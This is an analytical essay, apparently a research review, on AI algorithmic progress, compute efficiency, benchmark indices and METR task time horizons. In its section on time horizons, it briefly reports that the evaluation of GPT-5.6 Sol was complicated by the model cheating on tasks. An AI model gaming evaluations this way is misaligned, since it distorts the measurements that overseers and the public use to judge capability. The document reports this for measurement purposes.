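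Developers may also train their models to do well on the benchmarks. The same paper tested for this by comparing 9 benchmarks on which leading companies had reported results with 10 on which they had not. Models' estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This makes large-scale gaming of particular tests unlikely. It does not rule out broader targeting, since a model trained on a lot of mathematics will also do better on mathematics tests that its developer never reports.

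Finally, most of the compute estimates leave out post-training, while the capability scores include its benefits. If a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, its model looks twice as efficient as it is. Public data on post-training are too sparse to correct for this. Anthropic has informally estimated the gain from post-training at a factor of 3 per year, but it didn't explain how it got the figure.

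The gains of about 3 to 6 times a year are therefore more useful than those of 16 to 60 times for estimating how fast the best models improve. The higher figures are more relevant to how soon developers with less compute will gain a capability.

### The case for better data

Even a gain of 10 times a year, the middle of the range, is hard to explain by algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

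*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the gains credited to algorithms come from better data. Early language models learned from loosely filtered web pages. Developers now filter those pages carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use AI models to generate enormous numbers of exercises. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to more data that better match the tasks people care about. Spending on data supports the argument, since Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenues of around $1 billion.

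By this account, some of the efficiency gain depends on what people test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 retains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. Few people would want that information, but if Millidge is right, the newer model has not improved at everything.

Millidge's argument rests mostly on experience in the field. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of ordinary text, and training on mathematics or coding exercises would do little to improve a model's predictions of such text. Better-targeted data are therefore a more plausible explanation for the benchmark gains since 2023 than for the earlier trend.

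Millidge proposed a direct test in which old and new recipes are trained on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han have since run a version of it, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They used scores on ten fairly easy tests to measure how much compute each change saved. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the combined saving.

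However, the two gains overlapped. Multiplying them gives about 44-fold (12 × 3.7), but switching from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions improved efficiency only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han still describe the two as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects on test scores explains 88 percent of the variation between combinations of recipe and data. However, even when effects on scores add up, the gains in compute efficiency don't necessarily multiply.

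The result could be different for the largest training runs, which use over ten million times as much compute as these experiments did. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so careful filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Many improvements to recipes exist to keep very large training runs stable, and small runs gain nothing from them. Both effects would exaggerate the role of data. But Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and examples written by experts, and that omission would understate it.

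*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter language model whose developers started from an existing design and changed the data, the architecture and the training settings one after another. The new data improved all 13 reported scores, while the new settings mainly helped with mathematics. This supports the view that data matter a great deal, but the developers did not estimate how much compute the improvements would save.

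### Byrnes's inventory

Byrnes attempted a fuller accounting by examining each kind of improvement separately, starting with the core learning algorithm. Apart from the switch to the transformer and the better balance between a model's size and its data, Byrnes estimates that algorithmic improvements since 2018 combine to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. Mixture-of-experts models contributed a factor of 2 or 3, and five other well-known changes together contributed a factor of less than 1.5. Byrnes allows another factor of 2 for improvements that earlier studies missed.

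A second group of improvements lets models handle much longer texts. Byrnes considers these very important but has no figure for their effect. A third group is engineering that makes a particular model run faster on particular chips. It might give a 20-fold speedup over a careless first attempt, but the gains are limited because a chip cannot be more than 100 percent busy.

This third group is also easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its chip utilization falls from 60 to 40 percent because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. If its engineers then restore utilization to 60 percent, training runs 1.5 times as fast, but a calculation of training compute based on the number of chips and 60 percent utilization already includes that gain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and Byrnes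 suspects that such double counting inflates this estimate.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small program for training language models by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It can match GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, which makes it roughly 600 times cheaper after seven years. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data) = 600.

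Byrnes guessed these factors to fit the total, so they show only that the inventory is plausible. Still, removing hardware and engineering leaves a gain of 40 times in seven years, or 1.7 times a year, close to the 1.57 that Patel and Han measured. Both figures are for small models at about the level of GPT-2. The higher estimates for leading models probably include gains from synthetic data, distillation, post-training and scale-dependent improvements, which are hardly present in such small models.

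### What reasoning models added

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many steps before answering, are the largest recent improvement whose efficiency gain anyone has estimated. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 and probably built it on GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

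They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio was 9. Across several science and mathematics tests, it was around 10 for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, though individual results ranged from 1 to 100. The extra training probably increased compute by less than 20 percent.

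Only part of this was a gain in training efficiency. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without a long period of reasoning, which let Ho and Berg separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. On a logarithmic scale, each accounted for about half the gain, or a factor of about √10 ≈ 3.2. But longer reasoning made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which raises the cost of every answer. That half of the gain replaces training compute with inference compute.

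The benefits were also uneven. Models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, including one that involves guessing a photograph's location. They improved much more at mathematics, perhaps because computers can easily check the answers, which makes the subject well suited to reinforcement learning.

A one-time gain of this size can greatly affect a trend measured over a short period. A tenfold gain spread over two years is equivalent to a factor of 3.2 a year. Multiplied by the 2.8 a year that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training, it would give a factor of about 9 a year, close to Ho's best guess of 10. If no comparable improvement follows, the rate would fall back toward 3.

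In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training losses of its models. The blogger TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training and reasoning. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and measured the loss on a small sample. Pre-training may also have become more efficient during that period, since OpenAI may have reached the same loss with less compute. The loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, with a large drop by GPT-6.2, but it is unclear from the loss alone whether better algorithms or larger training runs were responsible.

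## Whether compute and algorithms multiply or depend on each other

Calculations of effective compute assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. If so, algorithms can keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows. If better methods instead save compute only in ever larger runs, algorithmic progress will slow as well.

### Comparing two methods at every scale

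A model's loss falls with training compute roughly along a power law. Suppose that with compute *C* an old method reaches a loss of *A*·*C*^(−*a*) and a new one *B*·*C*^(−*b*), where researchers find the four constants by training models of different sizes. (Loss here means only the avoidable part. No model can predict text perfectly, so researchers first subtract the loss that would always remain.) The new method's efficiency gain *g* is the factor by which the old method needs more compute to match it:

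*A*·(*gC*)^(−*a*) = *B*·*C*^(−*b*), so *g* = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*a*) · *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1).

If *b* equals *a*, the last term is 1, so the gain is the same at every scale, and compute and algorithms multiply. If *b* is larger than *a*, the gain grows with compute.

If *b* is smaller than *a*, the gain shrinks, and a method that helps in small experiments can be useless in a large run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many such innovations. Filtering out poor training data may be another example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

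### Small refinements and two large changes

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT made the most detailed test so far in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to see how much it contributes. In a small transformer, they measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Moving normalization, which keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range, to an earlier point in each layer cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Using a modern optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight corrections) cut it by a factor of 1.67. Different schedules for the size of the corrections changed the result by less than 5 percent.

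These gains overlapped. The baseline was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of language model that was common before the transformer and reads text one token at a time. If the separate gains multiplied, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but with all the changes in place it was only 7.9 times as efficient. So improvements to algorithms do not always multiply even with one another, perhaps because several of them fix the same problem.

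The team then trained models of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters to compare the exponents. A modern transformer and one with most of the changes since 2017 undone had nearly the same exponent, and so did transformers trained with the old and new optimizers, so these refinements multiply with compute. But the LSTM's exponent was 0.067, compared with 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

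The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on larger models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to test this. With 100 times as much compute, Kaplan's rule calls for a model 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much data, while the Chinchilla rule multiplies both by 10. A formula in the 2025 version of the MIT paper implies that switching from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7.3 at 10²³. This gain is hypothetical for many models, because nobody outside the companies knows which rule their developers followed.

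The MIT team has revised its estimates since 2025. The latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* halves the original total of 6,930, but the abstract of the same title for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still gives the original figure.

| | 2025 version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM in the experiments, at an easy and a harder level of loss | 6.3× and 26× | 7.9× and 29× |
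| Switch to the transformer, extrapolated to 2023 | 725× | 352× |
| Switch to the Chinchilla balance | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| The two switches' share of the total, on a logarithmic scale | 89% | 88% |

### Extrapolating a million times beyond the data

The large totals come from extending the fitted lines far beyond the experiments. In the 2025 version, the transformer's gain was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Compute grew 30-fold between those points and the gain grew 4.1-fold, so the gain rises roughly as *C*^0.42, because log 4.1 / log 30 ≈ 0.42. At 10²³ FLOP, which is 10⁸ times the compute of the first point, the gain would be

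6.3 × (10⁸)^0.42 ≈ 14,000.

The published figure for about that much compute was 21,400, which includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Without that factor, it would be 10,700, reasonably close to 14,000.

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP covers at least a factor of a million in compute. Anson Ho called this extrapolation heroic in the Epoch AI review. A small change in the exponent has a large effect over that range. If the revised gains of 7.9 and 29 also correspond to compute levels 30-fold apart, the exponent falls from 0.42 to 0.38, and the gain at 10²³ FLOP falls from 14,000 to about 9,000.

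Results from 2017 provide a partial check on the MIT team's fitted lines. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) calculated the transformer's gain from the translation tests in the paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-French model needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a small transformer did as well or better with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of at least 23-fold. A similar comparison for a larger transformer gives about 50-fold. The fitted lines imply a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels, so they seem roughly right over the first few powers of ten, though perhaps too steep.

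The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to tune transformers of every size, while Gundlach's team found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs. Better tuning might improve the LSTM's exponent. Several earlier studies found that changing a model's architecture or optimizer hardly affected the exponent, although one on speech recognition agreed with the MIT result.

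Other evidence suggests that the MIT paper understates scale dependence. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one putting it at 7 for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20 for 10²⁰ FLOP.

Sanderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with small language models at two scales. Improvements they expected to work at any scale, such as layer normalization, together gave a gain of up to 3.5. Methods they expected to need more compute made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones. This fits the theory but does not confirm its most important part, because the experiments were too small for those methods to produce a net gain.

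### Why compute and time are hard to separate

When efficiency gains depend on scale, measured algorithmic progress can continue without any new algorithms. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design with more compute each year, the design's efficiency gain over an LSTM grows 63 percent a year, according to the 2025 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. An annual rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without a stated reference method.

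The statistical studies in the previous section mostly treat algorithmic progress as a function of time, but compute has grown so steadily that this is hard to distinguish from a function of compute. For example, if training compute *C* grows fivefold a year, efficiency could rise 1.9-fold a year for two different reasons. Researchers could keep finding new algorithms at a rate that doesn't depend on compute, or, without any new discoveries, the gain from an existing method could grow as *C*^0.4, since 5^0.4 ≈ 1.9. Effective compute would grow 9.5-fold a year in both cases.

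| Growth of training compute per year | Growth of effective compute if new algorithms keep arriving | Growth of effective compute if the gain depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 9.5× | 9.5× |
| 3× | 5.7× | 4.7× |
| None | 1.9× | None |

While the fivefold trend in compute lasts, a forecaster can ignore whether compute and algorithms multiply or depend on each other. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this argument for its own model, in which a change of exponent has the same effect as a higher growth rate. The two cases lead to different forecasts only when compute growth slows.

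Historical data could distinguish the two possibilities if developers had trained old methods with a lot of compute and new methods with little. But they seldom train old methods with a lot of compute, because that would mean spending millions of dollars on an outdated design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has the same difficulty. Its main estimate assumes that better algorithms raise the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute without making it steeper. Testing that assumption would require frontier models trained with substantially different amounts of compute, so the paper leaves the question for future work.

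Forethought used the 2025 MIT estimates to calculate how much algorithmic efficiency would have improved without more compute. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but it would have improved only 155-fold if models had been trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. On a logarithmic scale, about half the gain did not require more compute, and almost all of that half came from the one-time switch to the transformer.

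Even this comparison assumes that researchers would have invented the same algorithms whether or not compute grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they may have developed algorithms for large-scale training because they saw compute growing. If compute had not grown, they might have looked for methods that save more in small runs, and progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP might have been greater than 155-fold.

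### Dividing progress into shares

Several studies nevertheless divide progress between compute and algorithms, and some use a method from game theory called the Shapley value. This method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much progress each one adds.

Suppose a lab increases its training compute 100-fold and switches to a new method that is 6 times as efficient as the old one at the original scale and 36 times as efficient at the new scale. Its effective compute grows 100 × 36 = 3,600-fold, or about 3.56 powers of ten.

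| Order | Gain credited to compute | Gain credited to the new method | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute first, then the new method | 100× (2.00 powers of ten) | 36× (1.56) | 56% |
| New method first, then more compute | 600× (2.78) | 6× (0.78) | 78% |
| Shapley value, the average of the two | 2.39 powers of ten | 1.17 powers of ten | 67% |

If the new method's gain had been 6 at both scales, the order would not have mattered. Here, compute and the new method together raise the gain another sixfold. The Shapley value splits the credit for this joint gain equally, which is fair but does not describe what would have happened without one of them. Without the extra compute, the laboratory would have lost 78 percent of its progress, and without the new method, 44 percent. These add up to 122 percent because both losses include the joint gain.

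Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI used Shapley values to divide credit for progress across about a hundred image-recognition models. They attributed roughly 45 percent to more compute, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to larger datasets. They also found that more than three-quarters of the algorithmic progress came from better use of compute, and the rest from better use of data.

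*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes Ho and colleagues' result for language models as a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms while compute grew by about seven powers of ten. Since 22,000 is 4.3 powers of ten, compute's share of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale is 7 / 11.3, or 62 percent. If much of the algorithmic gain depended on scale, compute was necessary for far more than 62 percent of the progress.

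Some algorithmic work can't be assigned a share of AI progress. In the Dwarkesh Podcast article on their experiments with old and new training recipes, Patel and Han argue that better recipes mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable. If training with the old recipe always breaks down at 10²⁵ FLOP, extra compute can't make it match the new one, so the efficiency gain has no finite value.

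### What 809 models show

The study that gives compute the most credit is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). It relates the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to their training compute, release period and developer. It attributes the remaining variation in scores to the individual models.

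A Shapley decomposition attributes only 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models to compute. Among models from the same company and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. For the best models, however, Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance. The figure was 77 percent for Meta's Llama 2, the best model in their first period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best in their last.

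Those percentages describe how the fitted equation builds up each model's score. The improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 is calculated separately, in log-odds, a scale that stretches out scores near 0 and 100 percent. More compute added 2.9 units, progress shared by all developers added 0.7, and the difference between the two companies added 0.3. The equation subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 was relative to Meta's. The total improvement was about 2.5 units, less than compute alone added.

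This result depends heavily on the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about 20 times the 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP that follows from Epoch AI's figures for the chips and the length of the run. With the lower figure, compute grew about 240-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 instead of 5,000-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 units in their equation, so compute would have added 1.9 units, or three-quarters of the improvement.

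Llama 2 is also a questionable starting point, because OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4 four months earlier. Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 came out 19 months apart. If compute had grown fivefold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, it would have increased only 13-fold in that time and added 0.9 units, not much more than the 0.7 from shared progress. These recalculations are approximate, since lower compute estimates would also change the fitted value of 0.79. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the uncertain estimates, compute still contributed the most at the frontier. But much of the contrast with other studies seems to come from the choice of models to compare.

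| Source | Progress measured | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (Erdil and Besiroglu) | Image recognition | 45% |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 62% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Best models since 2023 | 46% |
| Mertens and colleagues | From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 | Over 100% |
| Same, with the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 | Same | 75% |

The same equation gives the opposite answer for small models. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6 percent on MMLU-Pro after correction for guessing. Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0 percent with one-fiftieth of the training compute. The reduction in compute lowered the expected score by 1.4 units, and better methods made up for it. Compute's share is large when measured across the best models and negative when measured across the smallest models that reach a fixed score.

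Mertens and colleagues also checked whether extra compute had become more valuable over time, as it should if new methods were strongly scale-dependent, and found no significant change. Language models of this period were nearly all transformers, so the result agrees with the MIT experiments, in which old and new transformers had nearly the same exponent. The result also suggests that scale dependence came mainly from the switch to the transformer and may have contributed much less since 2022.

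### The gains of 2025

Capabilities rose in 2025 although the compute used in final training runs grew little. Epoch AI's Anson Ho sees this as a problem for the theory that progress comes mostly from scaling up a few old inventions, and thinks better data are a more likely explanation. Mertens and colleagues do not address the problem, since they left out ten reasoning models for lack of data on the compute used for reasoning. When they added those models as a check, compute's share at the frontier fell but remained the largest.

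The objection is strong against the theory that new gains require *growth* in compute, but weaker against the theory that a method needs a certain *level* of compute before it works. Reinforcement learning, for example, works by strengthening correct answers, so it can't improve a model that never gives one. Beren Millidge argues that it began to work partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to succeed some of the time. Ho likewise suspects that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time. By 2024, developers had already trained models above that level, so a new method could produce large gains without a larger pre-training run.

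Post-training compute also grew, but this growth is hard to see in totals dominated by pre-training. Ho mentions an experiment in which improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve, a sign that their benefit depends on scale. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends strongly on scale, but found no conclusive evidence.

The 2025 gains therefore rule out the strictest form of dependence, in which algorithms contribute nothing new unless compute grows, but they do not show that researchers could have made the same progress with 2019 computers.

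### What larger experiments would settle

The most direct test would be to train LSTMs and transformers well beyond 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the fitted exponents hold, increasing compute from 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP would cut the LSTM's avoidable loss by a factor of 2.2 and the transformer's by a factor of 2.9. If the two factors turned out nearly equal, the transformer's gain over the LSTM would have stopped growing, and the estimates in the thousands would be wrong.

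Such a test would cost very little compared with a leading laboratory's budget. At the speed, utilization and rental price assumed earlier for GPT-4.5, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $18,000. The total would be higher because LSTMs process tokens in sequence, which keeps chips less busy, and because each model size needs several runs to find good settings.

Comparing recent methods with one another would be more useful for forecasting, because a developer that already uses transformers gains nothing further from their advantage over the LSTM. Researchers could train models on each combination of recipe and dataset from 2020, 2023 and 2026, using 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP of compute. If the gains stayed constant across that range, recent progress would not have depended on larger runs. If the gains grew with compute, slower growth in compute would also reduce the benefit from algorithms. Patel and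 Han's version of this experiment stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suggest larger runs to test whether data or recipes depend more on scale.

Post-training would be harder to test. It depends on every choice made in pre-training, so researchers would have to vary many more things at once. Forethought adds that much of post-training's value probably lies in helping models with tasks unlike those they trained on, and that there is no agreed way to measure this.

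## Whether capabilities have kept growing exponentially

Compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown exponentially, but multiplying these inputs does not necessarily multiply what models can do. Capability has no natural unit, so whether it grows exponentially depends on how one measures it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, the best models have improved roughly linearly since late 2024. But the length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has grown exponentially.

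### Two scales for the same progress

Epoch AI builds the ECI with the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model with capability *C* gets a score of

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Because the benchmarks overlap, this also ranks models that never took the same test. Epoch stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

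If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and models one, two and three units more capable score 73, 88 and 95 percent. The gains in score shrink, but each unit multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by the same factor, about 2.7. The same progress is therefore slowing when measured by score, steady when measured by the index, and exponential when measured by the ratio.

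METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It indicates how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, which is usually several times less.

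A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was originally estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The two scales agree better than their shapes suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. The ECI now rises 14 points a year, which by this rule would correspond to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

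Even on a logarithmic scale of human time, equal steps are not equally difficult for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

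### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, *y* is capability, *t* is time, and the other letters are constants.

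| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Two separate lines | one for reasoning models, one for the rest | Changes once, with a possible jump |
| Line that may bend | the fit chooses whether and when | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by equal amounts |
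| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

METR's time horizons are on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth, and an exponential curve means the double exponential growth that Kurzweil proposed.

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released before a certain date, predicted the later ones, then moved the date forward by one release and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and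 checked whether leaving out a few points would change the ranking.

Progress on three of the four measures clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted the results best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

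A better training method would produce one bend in the line, while feedback would keep bending it upward. Epoch's result favors the single bend, but several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test does not rule out feedback.

The later data look much the same. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the ECI had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It still described the rise as linear. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is slightly faster, but it covers a shorter period and possibly different benchmarks.

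### Time horizons, and tasks that are too short

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates with a larger set of tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At these rates, the time horizon grows by a factor of 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

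| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

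Some of the faster growth came from the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 by 35 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper.

Fithian's finding raises another doubt, because models crossed the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes during 2023 and 2024. But it cannot explain the later growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, all of which was beyond that stretch. The horizon grew from 1 hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

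The more serious problem is that METR has few tasks hard enough for the strongest models to fail, and it needs those failures to find where a model's success rate falls to 50 percent. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and for 26 of those METR had estimated the human time without measuring it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures to set an upper limit on its time horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

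By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how it treated cheating. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

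Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off work to do it.

METR nevertheless released an update in November 2026 that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate, about tenfold growth a year, is slower than the 89-day doubling, but the two rates come from different tasks, so the difference is poor evidence of a slowdown.

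### Diminishing returns

A skeptic can accept all these measurements and still see diminishing returns. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so each equal step costs a multiple of the last. To match a year of recent progress on that paper's scale, a developer that relied on compute alone would need

e^(0.55/0.168) ≈ 26

times as much compute, and about 700 times as much to match two years. Loss gives a similar picture. With the exponent of 0.093 that the MIT team measured for transformers, halving the avoidable loss takes 2^(1/0.093) ≈ 1,700 times the compute. In this view, an exponential rise in spending has bought steady improvement, and the improvement will slow when the spending does.

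The usual reply is that steady improvement can have growing practical value. If a single mistake ruins a job, a model that gets 1 percent of steps wrong has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps, and at 0.25 percent, 277. The first halving lowers the error rate by half a percentage point and the second by only a quarter, but each roughly doubles the length of job the model can finish.

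The example helps to explain how time horizons can grow exponentially while scores rise slowly, but real models do not fail in quite this way. If they did, the length of task they complete with 80 percent success would be about a third of the length at 50 percent. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at 1 hour for 80 percent success and 14 hours for 50 percent. This wide gap and GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on two-hour tasks both suggest that models often fail because they lack an ability the task requires, which they would still lack if they made fewer small mistakes.

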